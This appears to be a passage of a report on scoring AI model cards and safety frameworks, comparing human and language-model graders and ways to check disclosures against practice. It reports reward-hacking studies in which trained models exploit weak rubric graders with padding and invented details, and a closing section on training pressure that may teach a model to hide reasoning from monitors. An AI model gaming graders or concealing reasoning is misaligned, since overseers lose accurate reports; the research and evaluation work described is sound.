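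A good criterion gives some credit to a company that says it did not test something. Blankvoort and colleagues accept "not known" as an answer on when a provider collected certain datasets, and McCaslin and colleagues let a company explain why it could not compare a model with human experts. Without such credit, admitting a gap scores no better than leaving the answer blank, and a careless grader may score filler above both. But the credit has to be much smaller than the credit for a result, or companies will stop testing. A quarter of a point seems about right. The company must also name what it left out, such as handwritten forms, which would matter to a tax office. "We have not tested every situation" does not qualify, because it is true of every model.

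Filler should cost something, and so should contradictions. Giving filler zero seems enough until one considers that graders make mistakes. If a grader wrongly accepts a fraction *p* of generic sentences and deducts *d* points for each one caught, a generic sentence earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

This is negative when *d* is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If graders credit one generic sentence in ten, a deduction of 0.12 is enough to make filler lose points on average. A large deduction would be risky, because graders will sometimes mistake a useful sentence for filler, and a company's lawyers may insist on certain disclaimers. The scheme for training summaries has a mild version of this rule, and even Apertus lost a few points for superfluous text.

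To find contradictions, the grader can compare a document's sections with each other. If a company recommends a model for "a wide range of business documents" but tested it only on forms, it should lose points for claiming more than its evidence supports. Companies that publish more have more chances to contradict themselves, so the grader should deduct points only when the conflict could mislead someone.

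The last rule is to weight criteria by their use to the reader. Blankvoort and colleagues give a weight of 20 to each question about the list of large public datasets, and a weight of 1 to the date the model went on sale. These weights suit a photographer who wants to know whether a company used her pictures. But choosing weights always means assuming a particular reader, and Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet consulted the rights holders who would use the summaries. The separate scores for each section partly make up for this.

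### Three criteria rewritten

The table applies the rules to three weak criteria. The sentence about pausing is invented, and the one about security uses xAI's phrase.

| Weak criterion | Generic sentence that meets it | Stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Does the card describe the model's limitations? | "The model may make mistakes." | For each language listed under intended use, does the card give the share of fields misread, the number of forms tested and the month of the test, or state that the company did not test that language? |
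| Does the framework cover pausing development? | "We may pause development where appropriate." | Does the company state which test result will stop development, who can order the stop and what must change before work resumes? |
| Does the framework cover protection against theft? | "We have implemented appropriate information security standards." | Does the company name its main security measures and give the date and scope of the last outside check? |

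The new criterion on limitations suits form-reading software but would make no sense for a chatbot. A rubric for many kinds of model would have to cover each use the card lists and let the developer choose how to measure error. A company could avoid either version by listing no languages or uses, so the grader should treat a missing list as a failure. If a company responds by listing only the languages it has tested, the criterion has worked as intended.

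The criterion on pausing would give no credit to the invented sentence and only partial credit to most real frameworks. OpenAI, for example, commits to halting development at its critical threshold but does not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Like SaferAI's criteria, the new wording has a limit: a company could meet it with a threshold that no model will reach for years. An expert has to judge the threshold, as under GovAI's rubric.

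The criterion on theft depends on the outside check. A company can name an encryption standard in a few words, even if it uses that standard on only half its computers. A company that has protected nothing would find it much harder to produce a dated check with a stated scope.

### The two cards again

Counting only checkable claims reverses the ranking of the two invented cards for form-reading software. The next table also deducts 0.2 points for each generic entry. It then shows the score each company would get if it replaced its generic entries or blanks with specific admissions about what it has not tested or decided, each worth 0.25 points.

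| Scoring rule | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each heading with text | 10 | 6 |
| One point for each heading with a checkable claim | 2 | 6 |
| The same, minus 0.2 for each generic entry | 0.4 | 6 |
| After replacing generic entries and blanks with admissions | 4 | 7 |

Card A's company can now gain most by being honest. It could raise its score from 0.4 to 4 in an afternoon by making eight admissions, and its customers would learn that nobody has checked the software for bias. After that, each further gain of 0.75 requires an actual fact, such as the result of a bias test. Card B's company can no longer outscore others by writing "We follow best practice" under safety.

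A count of checkable claims still gives a version number the same weight as an error rate. If intended use, evaluation, limitations and bias counted double, Card A would score 3 of 14 points (21 percent) and Card B would score 10 (71 percent). Both cards would also lose points under a criterion that required test conditions. Card A reports 96 percent accuracy and Card B 91 percent, but neither company explains what kind of forms it tested on, so a buyer cannot conclude that Card A's software is better.

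### Objections to strict criteria

Strict grading takes far more work. Stelling and colleagues wrote over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions about little more than 100 pages of frameworks. That is feasible for twelve companies, but not for the hundreds of thousands of cards on Hugging Face. Companies also have to do more work, though perhaps less than it seems. McCaslin and colleagues tried not to ask for much beyond what a rigorous test already involves, and found that many of their own sample answers took only a few sentences. Strict criteria don't necessarily favour large companies either. The Swiss initiative behind Apertus scored nearly three times as high for transparency as Microsoft, and told Blankvoort and colleagues that the scheme could help small providers fill in their summaries. The extra work would be greatest for a company that has not done the tests, which is largely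 the purpose.

More demanding criteria also leave more to the grader's judgement. Two people may well disagree on whether a company has described its test "in sufficient detail". Reed and colleagues had two analysts grade most of the benchmarks separately. All three authors then discussed every judgement, voted on the few remaining disagreements, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Even so, they expect that reasonable people would dispute some of their grades. Precise wording reduces disagreement on some criteria, such as whether a provider has listed its languages, but it cannot remove disagreement about whether a reason is convincing.

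The hardest objection is that a company may have good reasons to keep a fact secret. Details of a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and the methods for getting the best performance from a model may be commercially valuable. If a company publishes its test questions, later models may learn the answers in training, which would make the test useless. Under a rubric that gives points only for published facts, a company would lose points for being careful. OpenAI scored 10 percent on one of SaferAI's security criteria because it declined to state what level of protection it considers sufficient, and a grader cannot tell from the framework whether OpenAI was being prudent or had not decided.

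Publishing part of a test can help when publishing all of it would be risky. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions tested memory or planning. One example question, with the pathogen's name blacked out, would have shown which at little risk.

When even that is too much to disclose, McCaslin and colleagues let a company keep its points if it confirms that it gave the details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides a statement about them. This statement can also be boilerplate, since "Independent experts have reviewed our safeguards" would fit any developer. The grader should require it to include the reviewer's name, the date, what they saw and what they concluded.

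## Grading with people and with language models

A strict criterion doesn't help if the grader applies it loosely, for instance by giving full credit for an error rate when the criterion also requires the test conditions. The grader can be one person, two people with a third to resolve disagreements, a language model, a panel of models from different companies, or a model that finds the relevant passages for a person to judge. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers use checklists to grade how fully a paper reports its methods. This is similar to grading a model card, since both involve deciding whether a document contains certain information.

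### What people cost and how often they agree

In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026), an expert needed about 20 minutes per paper to answer 21 yes-or-no questions. At that rate, 500 model cards would take one person about a month. A single grader is likely to apply much the same standard to every document, but nobody else checks for mistakes.

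The usual safeguard is to have a second person grade each document. For *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025), ten specialists in research methods graded 150 reports of medical trials on 37 items. Two of them marked each report independently, for a total of 11,100 judgements, and a senior colleague then settled the differences.

Two people can still have very different standards, especially when the question is broad. For *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated the quality of 100 model and dataset cards on a scale from 1 to 5. On one set of cards edited by a program, one expert's average was 4.48 and the other's was 3.67, and their ratings correlated at only 0.44. Three language models gave the same cards averages between 3.02 and 4.30. Both experts rated the edited cards higher than the unedited ones, by 0.7 to 0.8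 points on average, so changing the expert made about as much difference as editing the cards. An index should therefore have the same grader mark a given criterion for every company, because a grader who is equally lenient to everyone does little harm to the comparison.

### What a single language model gets wrong

Grading with a language model is far cheaper than grading with people. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on a checklist for systematic reviews, which are papers that combine the results of earlier studies. Grading a paper cost between 0.2 and 60 cents and took between half a minute and five minutes. The models matched human marks on 71 to 83 percent of items. Average accuracy fell from 79 to 45 percent when the models were not given the checklist.

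In a test on 120 reviews, Qwen3-Max agreed with people on 95 percent of the items they had found in the paper but on only 49 percent of those they had marked as missing, so it gave credit for about half of the missing items. For 14 items, it credited every paper that lacked the item, including all 92 papers that did not explain how they had tabulated their results. In a smaller test, GPT-5 credited only 14 percent of the missing items but also rejected 23 percent of those that were present. The choice of model therefore depends on which error is more acceptable. For a score meant to resist boilerplate, undeserved credit is worse because it lets filler raise the score.

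Van der Kuil and colleagues examined why five language models disagreed with experts. One question was whether a paper reported the size of each group for all the statistical models tried. The language models often answered yes after finding the sizes for only some of the statistical models, while the experts answered no. Another question required a plot for each statistical model, but the language models accepted a single plot. The team split such questions in two, replaced vague terms with things a reader can see on the page, and removed a few questions that remained ambiguous.

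To measure the effect they used Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when most answers are the same. Two graders who each credit a random tenth of the criteria will agree on 82 percent of them, but their kappa will be about zero. On the same 38 papers, kappa between the experts and the language models rose from 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73 after the rewrite, though removing the worst questions must have helped. The models' ranking of papers resembled the experts' ranking when van der Kuil and colleagues counted only questions with high agreement, but barely resembled it when they counted only those with low agreement. They suggest having a model grade the clear questions and people grade the rest.

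Smaller studies had similar results. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) covered 17 rheumatology papers and found complete agreement on standard formatting items but less on complex questions of method, probably because the models relied on surface information. In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES)* (2026), which graded an AI system for local government, the model grader broadly agreed with people but favoured the middle of the scale and never used the lowest rating, which is the one filler deserves. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) compared policy documents on AI safety and found that model scores differed from the experts' consensus by one to two points on a five-point scale. It recommends using the model for drafts that people then review.

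A poor rubric also makes a good grader perform badly. In *RubricBench* (2026), a Gemini model picked the better of two answers 83 percent of the time with human-written rubrics and 54 percent of the time with model-written ones, barely better than chance. Human graders did worse with the model-written rubrics too.

### Panels, and models that search for people

A panel of models reduces the influence of any one model's quirks and makes it less likely that, for example, an OpenAI model alone decides the grade of an OpenAI document. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 percent of criteria. Measured against the judgments of medical and scientific experts, the models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1,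 which weights passes and fails equally. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the models share some errors, and a majority vote cannot correct an error that all of them make.

In the other arrangement, the model searches and a person decides. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) applied something close to this to 26 models that write code. For each document and topic, a language model answers five yes-or-no questions about the evidence and must supply a passage from the document for each yes. A program then rejects some passages that plainly do not support the answer. The marks matched a person's exactly 69 percent of the time, while two people matched each other 79 percent of the time. A reviewer can check such a grade by reading one passage instead of a whole report. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also has a program search for evidence.

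When Xu and colleagues graded only the model cards, the average was 1.77 out of 5. It rose to 2.82 when they also followed the cards' references to research papers and other documents. But some references led to evidence about a different version of the model, so someone has to check which model a passage describes.

The next table summarises the choices. Its figures come from different documents and different measures, so they allow only a rough comparison.

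| Grader | Cost per document | Agreement | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | About 20 minutes for 21 questions | Nobody to compare with | Personal leniency or strictness |
| Two people and a third | More than twice as much | 79 percent exact on narrow questions; correlation of 0.44 on overall quality | Different standards |
| One language model | 0.2 to 60 cents | 71 to 83 percent with people | Credit for partial or missing information |
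| Three models | About three times as much as one | 95 to 97 percent with each other; 79 to 81 out of 100 against experts | Errors that all three share |
| A model that searches and a person who decides | The model's cost and the time to read the passages | 69 percent exact before the person decides | Passages the model misses or assigns to the wrong product |

### The NeurIPS checklist assistant

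In nearly all these comparisons, the writers did not know that a language model would grade them. An experiment at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, gives an early view of what happens when they do. Authors there attach a checklist of 15 questions to their papers and justify each answer. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered them a GPT-4-based assistant that compared the checklist with the paper and suggested improvements (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*). Only the authors saw its feedback.

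The assistant received 234 submissions and told every author to improve between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers, so its marks did little to distinguish careful authors from careless ones. Its most common comment on each question was generic. Still, about 70 percent of the 63 authors who completed both surveys found the assistant useful. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. When authors resubmitted a paper, more than half of the justifications they had changed at least doubled in length.

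Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether better marks required a better paper. They gave another language model the assistant's feedback and had it rewrite the justifications in up to three attempts, while the papers stayed the same. Average marks rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications described computer hardware that the paper never mentioned or gave a placeholder address for the code, and the assistant gave these full marks. It had the paper and could have noticed the problems, but it treated the justifications as evidence.

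GPT-4 is now an old model. A design like ES-Trace's, which requires a passage from the document, would prevent some of these errors, but it would not help if the company had put the invented fact in the document. Newer experiments have applied much more pressure than three attempts do.

### Training a model against a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to score well on rubrics. In this method, a model answers a question many times, a grader marks each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each medical or scientific question had its own weighted rubric. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and open. They trained one version with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three stronger models also graded the answers, but the training didn't use its marks.

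Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had only just begun to credit, and asked how many of these new points the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

For example, if the model newly earns ten equally weighted points and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent. The rate leaves out points the model could already earn, so it reflects what the model learned in the latest stretch of training. It is probably an underestimate, because a point doesn't count as rejected if even one panel member accepts it.

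| Training grader | Field | Share of new points that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39 to 65 percent |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63 to 75 percent |
| Strong | Medicine | 15 to 21 percent, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19 to 28 percent, with no upward trend |

Under the weak grader, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Versions of the model with two and four times as many parameters showed the same growth in rejected points. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its improvement.

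Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds. In 36.0 percent of cases, the grader gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion with several parts, as van der Kuil's models did with the group sizes. In 34.6 percent, it treated something unstated as stated. In the remaining 29.4 percent, it matched too loosely, such as by accepting a sentence on the right topic in place of the required claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, and in nearly the same proportions, so a better grader reduces all three kinds. A rubric designer can also help by giving each required fact its own criterion and instructing the grader to credit only what the text states.

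### When the grader is right and the rubric is wrong

Better grading did not solve the whole problem. A panel of three models compared the original medical model's answers with those of the version trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it judged without the rubric.

The trained model's answers were almost three times as long. Without the rubric, the panel rated them 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. It rated them about one point lower overall.

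The likely explanation is what earned points. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something held 90.2 percent of the weight, and the trained model met 42.5 percent of them, up from 27.6 percent. Criteria that require correctness or the absence of something undesirable held only 8.6 percent, and the share the model met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent.

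These presence criteria include more than those a mere mention can satisfy. About half of the total weight was on specific statements that generic text could not supply, such as one about blood plasma in pregnancy. The answers still got worse because little in the rubric penalised the mistakes and padding around the required statement. This supports deducting points for filler and contradictions in AI documents too.

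Companies differ from the medical model in ways that could make them game a score less or more than it did. They publish a card only a few times a year, while the model wrote about a million graded answers in training. They also have lawyers and a reputation to protect, and they can run a missing test, whereas the model could change only its words. On the other hand, they can read the rubric, which the model never saw during training, and have a language model mark each draft against it for a few cents. The experiment therefore shows what heavy optimisation does to a score, but gives little evidence of how hard companies will push.

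The reference graders are also models. They agree with experts about as often as two human graders agreed with each other in earlier studies, but the researchers do not rule out errors that the reference graders share with the training graders. The explanation for the bad answers rests on correlations. Within each prompt, longer answers tended to meet more presence criteria, but length had no such link with the other kind of criteria. Nobody has yet trained the same model on reweighted rubrics to see whether the decline disappears, and each set-up had only one training run.

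### Other experiments and their remedies

In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another Scale AI team proposed ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step and grading all answers to the same question on the same remaining ones. This improved the score from a stronger grader by up to 7 points out of 100 on science questions and 3 on medical ones. Dropping 60 percent was worse than dropping none. On medical questions, the largest model still received undeserved credit on about 37 percent of criteria, compared with 40 percent without dropout. The training grader's errors were again mostly undeserved credit, and it wrongly refused credit on at most 3.1 percent of criteria.

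An index could copy this by publishing all its criteria and randomly choosing which ones count after the documents are in. This probably would not deter boilerplate, because the team's analysis shows that random omission changes only the scale of one answer's expected advantage over another. A company that wants the highest expected score would still write the same card. Random omission works in training because the added noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on a single criterion. For an index, it would be more useful for saving labour, since people could mark a third of the criteria carefully instead of rushing through all of them.

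In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known weakness in the grader, a bonus for an irrelevant feature such as certain words, a particular layout or self-praise. The model found and exploited the weakness in six of eight set-ups. On a set of instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the favoured words at step 116 and self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, the favoured words had appeared slightly more often in good answers, while self-praise had appeared more often in bad ones. A shortcut that resembles good work is thus easier for a model to find, and probably harder for a grader to recognise. Wang and colleagues also built a program that searches training records for the point where exploitation begins. The equivalent for documentation would be to compare several years of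 a company's cards with their scores.

The experiment closest to AI documentation is in *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which had models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the probability that a drug prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. A model-written rubric gave full credit for "0.0%". An answer with that figure scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no probability scored 36. Similarly, a company that admits it has not tested its system on handwritten forms could score lower than one that prints an unfounded number.

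Another model could write an unsupported answer that scored at least as well as the honest one on 8 to 26 percent of 150 such questions, depending on which model had written the rubric. On 45 especially hard questions, none of the rubrics that followed a careful list of permitted and forbidden claims failed. But when Qin and colleagues changed only the model that checked the answers against this list, the failure rate of one set of rubrics on those questions rose from 33 percent to 76 or 67 percent. An index that uses a model should therefore name it and publish the instructions it received. *LLJ Cards* (2026) offers five forms for documenting how someone chose, built and tested a model grader.

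*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the most practical approach, testing the rubric for weaknesses before using it. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, the rubric required only the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the revision. After up to seven rounds, scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, 3.1 percentage points more than the best rival method. Training with these rubrics then gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

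### Calibrating the grader

The same idea suits a documentation index and requires no model training. Before grading, the index-maker writes perhaps twenty fluent but generic cards for invented products and twenty plainly worded cards full of checkable claims, then mixes both sets with real documents without telling the graders which are which. The share of points the generic cards earn is the rubric's floor, the score a company can get without disclosing anything specific. Goldberg and colleagues did something similar when they planted errors in some of the checklists they used to tune their assistant.

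The results are most useful criterion by criterion. The figures in this table are invented.

| Criterion | Generic cards credited, of 20 | Specific cards credited, of 20 | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an error rate for each language | 0 | 19 | Keep it |
| Describes the tests in sufficient detail | 7 | 18 | Split it into named facts |
| Expresses a commitment to safety | 20 | 20 | Remove it |
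| Gives the date and scope of the last outside security check | 0 | 9 | Find out why the grader rejects good answers |

The floor of this rubric is 27 points out of 80, or 34 percent, so a company that scores 40 percent has told its readers very little. Removing the criterion on commitment lowers the floor to 12 percent. A grader that credits none of the twenty cards could still accept up to about 14 percent of generic entries in the long run, and ruling out a rate above 5 percent takes about sixty cards.

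The next check compares the rubric with readers' overall judgements. The index-maker shows pairs of real documents to intended readers, such as people who buy software for an office, and asks which would help them more. If the rubric and the readers choose the same document in only half of the pairs, the rubric does no better than chance. In the Scale AI experiment, rubric scores and overall judgements agreed on 27.8 percent of the medical prompts where both had a clear winner. On HealthBench, where criteria against undesirable content have 22.5 percent of the weight, they agreed on 58.5 percent. The questions also differed, so the weights may not explain the gap. Readers can also prefer a document because it is well written, so a disagreement is a reason to reread the pair and look for a missing criterion, not proof that the rubric is wrong.

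Finally, a second grader re-marks a random sample, perhaps a fifth of all judgements, without seeing the original marks. If a model did the first marking, the second grader should be a person, because another model may repeat its errors. The index-maker should publish kappa as well as the percentage of agreement, and count how often each grader was more generous. If nearly all the errors are undeserved credits, people can concentrate on checking the points the model awarded, which saves a lot of work when most documents score low. They still need to sample the points it withheld, since Qwen3-Max missed one particular item in 50 of the 58 reviews that included it.

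The index-maker should repeat these checks whenever the model or its instructions change, and run the same document through the grader several times. When Goldberg and colleagues graded papers repeatedly, the marks varied less between runs on the same paper than between papers for every question except the one on ethics. They could also have tested the grader on a card with precise but invented test results. A grader who reads only the card cannot mark it down for the invention, however strict the criteria are.

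## Checking what the document says against what the company does

Suppose the form-reading company writes that its model misread four percent of dates in the March test, when the real figure was fourteen percent. The sentence would get full marks even under a strict criterion. SaferAI's graders could likewise give credit for promises that companies don't keep.

A specific sentence can be false even if nobody lied. An employee may have copied it from another company or misunderstood what the product does, or the product may have changed since the sentence was written.

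### What an outsider can check

A checker can test some claims against public evidence, such as release dates or the data an app sends from the checker's own phone. For other claims, the checker needs access to the model to repeat a test. Checking claims about training data, security or decisions inside the company usually requires internal records or interviews with staff. The table applies this to four invented claims about the form-reading software.

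| Claim | Public evidence | Access to the model | Internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Version 3.0, released on 12 June." | Settles it | Not needed | Not needed |
| "Misread 14 percent of dates on Polish forms in March." | Little help | A repeat test shows whether the figure is plausible | The test log settles it |
| "Trained on 1.2 million forms from two tax offices." | The tax offices might confirm it | Little help | Contracts and data records settle it |
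| "We did not test handwritten forms." | Only if the company contradicts itself elsewhere | No help | Test logs could reveal a test that the company kept quiet |

The last claim is an admission, but it could still be false. A company that got a terrible result on handwriting could claim that it never ran the test and get the partial credit for honesty.

A repeat test will rarely match the published figure exactly. If the true error rate is 14 percent, a checker who tries 200 dates will usually get between 9 and 19 percent, so finding 17 percent is no evidence against the company. With 2,000 dates, the range narrows to about 12.5 to 15.5 percent. The checker also needs similar forms and the same version of the model, which outsiders often lack.

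Testers usually need the developer's agreement to get access. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists its evaluations alongside *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and it did most of the recent ones in partnership with the developer. In 2025 it tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, without involving any company. Even with access, testers may not know what to look for. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reported that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

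*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Older disclosure schemes also trusted companies in this way but gave governments very little power to check what they said.

### A privacy code that only browsers read

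In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published P3P, a format that let websites describe their privacy practices in code. A compact policy was a short version that used three- and four-letter codes to describe a site's cookies, the small files it stores in a visitor's browser. Internet Explorer read these codes and, by default, rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they came with no compact policy or one that did not meet the browser's criteria. Websites were therefore graded automatically against a known rubric and penalized for failing.

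Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and wrote a program to look for invalid, missing or contradictory codes. It found errors in 11,176 policies, or 34 percent. A few large hosts account for many of these, and counting each domain once lowers the figure to 24 percent. Internet Explorer still accepted 98 percent of the faulty policies, because it checked only for particular bad combinations and ignored meaningless codes. Amazon's entire policy was the meaningless code "AMZN", and Facebook's had been "HONK" in 2009.

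The policies without errors are more worrying for anyone who grades documents. A blog article recommended a string of codes that would prevent a site's cookies from being blocked at any privacy setting, and Leon and colleagues found that exact string 4,360 times, in 13 percent of their sample. It had no formal errors, and each code in it stood for a definite claim about what the site did with data, so a grader who rewarded specific wording would have scored it well. The researchers then looked for the human-readable privacy policies of 30 sites that used the string. Half of the sites had none, and none of the other policies properly matched the codes.

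TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 391 of the sites with compact policies, and 34 percent of those had errors, the same as in the whole sample. Leon and colleagues infer that TRUSTe was not reviewing the codes when it issued seals. They also suggest that if Internet Explorer began rejecting the errors their program could detect, companies would correct those errors but might make more of the kind that a program cannot detect.

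### Labels in the app stores

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label for each new or updated app, listing the data the app collects and why. Apple states that it has not verified the labels. A researcher who controls the phone can check part of a label by recording what the app sends.

In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) compared the privacy labels of 1,687 apps from the German App Store with the data the apps sent. They put 18 pieces of bait data on the phones, opened each app without touching anything in it, and searched the outgoing traffic for the bait. They found that 276 apps, or 16 percent, sent data that their labels did not declare. The true number may be higher, since an app may send much more once somebody uses it.

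*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that operates an app's screens as a user would. It fully tested 5,102 apps and found that 3,423 (67 percent) had labels that did not match their behaviour, usually because the developer had left out some data altogether. The figure is so much higher partly because the team deliberately picked apps that used sensitive phone functions or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies. Neither study therefore gives the share of all apps with false labels. Android seems no better, since *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 apps in which 81 percent misrepresented their data practices.

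Many of these developers probably did not know that their labels were false. Apps often contain code from other companies, for example to count visitors, and the developer has to declare whatever that code collects. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 sets of instructions that such companies give developers for filling in the label, and found that 14 were wrong, incomplete or vague. One supplier, Flurry, collected precise locations through 76 apps but did not tell developers to declare location. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), which tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, found that third-party code contradicted the label much more often than developers' own code did. AI developers also depend on outside suppliers for data and tests, and can pass on those suppliers' mistakes.

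Publicity can get a label corrected quickly. According to MacRumors' *More Than a Dozen Apps With 'Misleading or Flat-Out Inaccurate' Privacy Labels* (2021), the game Match 3D changed its label after a journalist found it sending an identifier for his phone to more than a dozen companies. Apple responded that it conducts routine audits and can reject updates or remove apps. But the larger, later studies still found thousands of false labels, so developers had little reason to expect an audit.

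### Promises to share data

Medical researchers often end a paper by saying they will share their data on request. Many journals require some statement on data, and this one takes no effort to write. It is also very easy to check by sending an email.

In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak checked every article that 333 open-access journals published in January 2019 and wrote to the 1,792 authors who had promised to share their data. Of these, 254 replied and 122 (6.8 percent) provided the data. Authors who had made no such promise complied at the same rate, so the statement did not help readers predict whether they would get the data.

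Other studies have found similar results, though some of the samples are tiny. In *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, requests went unanswered for all five trials that had promised data on request. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials in three leading medical journals. Of the 334 that declared data sharing, only two had a data set publicly available on a journal's website, although some researchers may have planned to share elsewhere or later. An unanswered request doesn't prove bad faith, since people change jobs and ethics committees can forbid sharing, but the reader still doesn't get the data.

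AI documents contain offers such as "further details are available on request". A grader should give such an offer no credit until somebody has made a request. The EU's template for training summaries asks for a contact address, so a grader could send one simple question to that address, such as which month the company last collected data, and score the reply.

### What AI companies promised the White House

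In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed up to eight voluntary AI commitments secured by the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

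The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies scored worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

The paper's title suggests a little more than its method can show. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published about themselves and excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They did this for fairness, but note that it lets companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish. A company with excellent security gets zero if it doesn't discuss it, while a company that describes a security programme it has hardly started could get the point. The study usefully measures whether companies published evidence of keeping their promises, but it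 cannot show whether that evidence is true.

Some points also went to companies that had done nothing. Watermarking helps people recognise AI-made sound and images, and companies that make no models of this kind received full marks for it. This raised the average from 84 percent, among the eight companies that do make them, to 92 percent. Meta got a point for protecting children through partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. They say the commitment was too vague to support a stricter standard. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that they have been met, and that companies report what they have done, for example after six months.

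Sometimes the check only requires comparing dates. xAI, which was not among the sixteen, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published a model card about six weeks later. It had signed different commitments, agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which called for transparency but set no deadline for documenting each model. Critics could see that the card was missing but could not cite a missed deadline. New York's requirement that a report accompany each new release will make such delays easy to establish. An index can already show the delay by recording each model's release date next to its card's publication date.

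### Outside reviews of risk reports

Only company insiders, or outsiders the company gives access to, can check most claims about training and safeguards. Anthropic began giving METR access in 2025. An Anthropic report had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a model acting against its developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked the report.

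METR read the full report, including the passages that Anthropic would remove before publication, and an internal critique of it. It then gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. METR asked that employees be able to read the company's answers, and it also asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

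The most useful result came from a follow-up question. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its written reasoning, and training that rewards harmless-looking reasoning can teach the model to hide reasoning that looks harmful. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. No reader of the public version could have caught this, and apparently the staff who answered hadn't known either.

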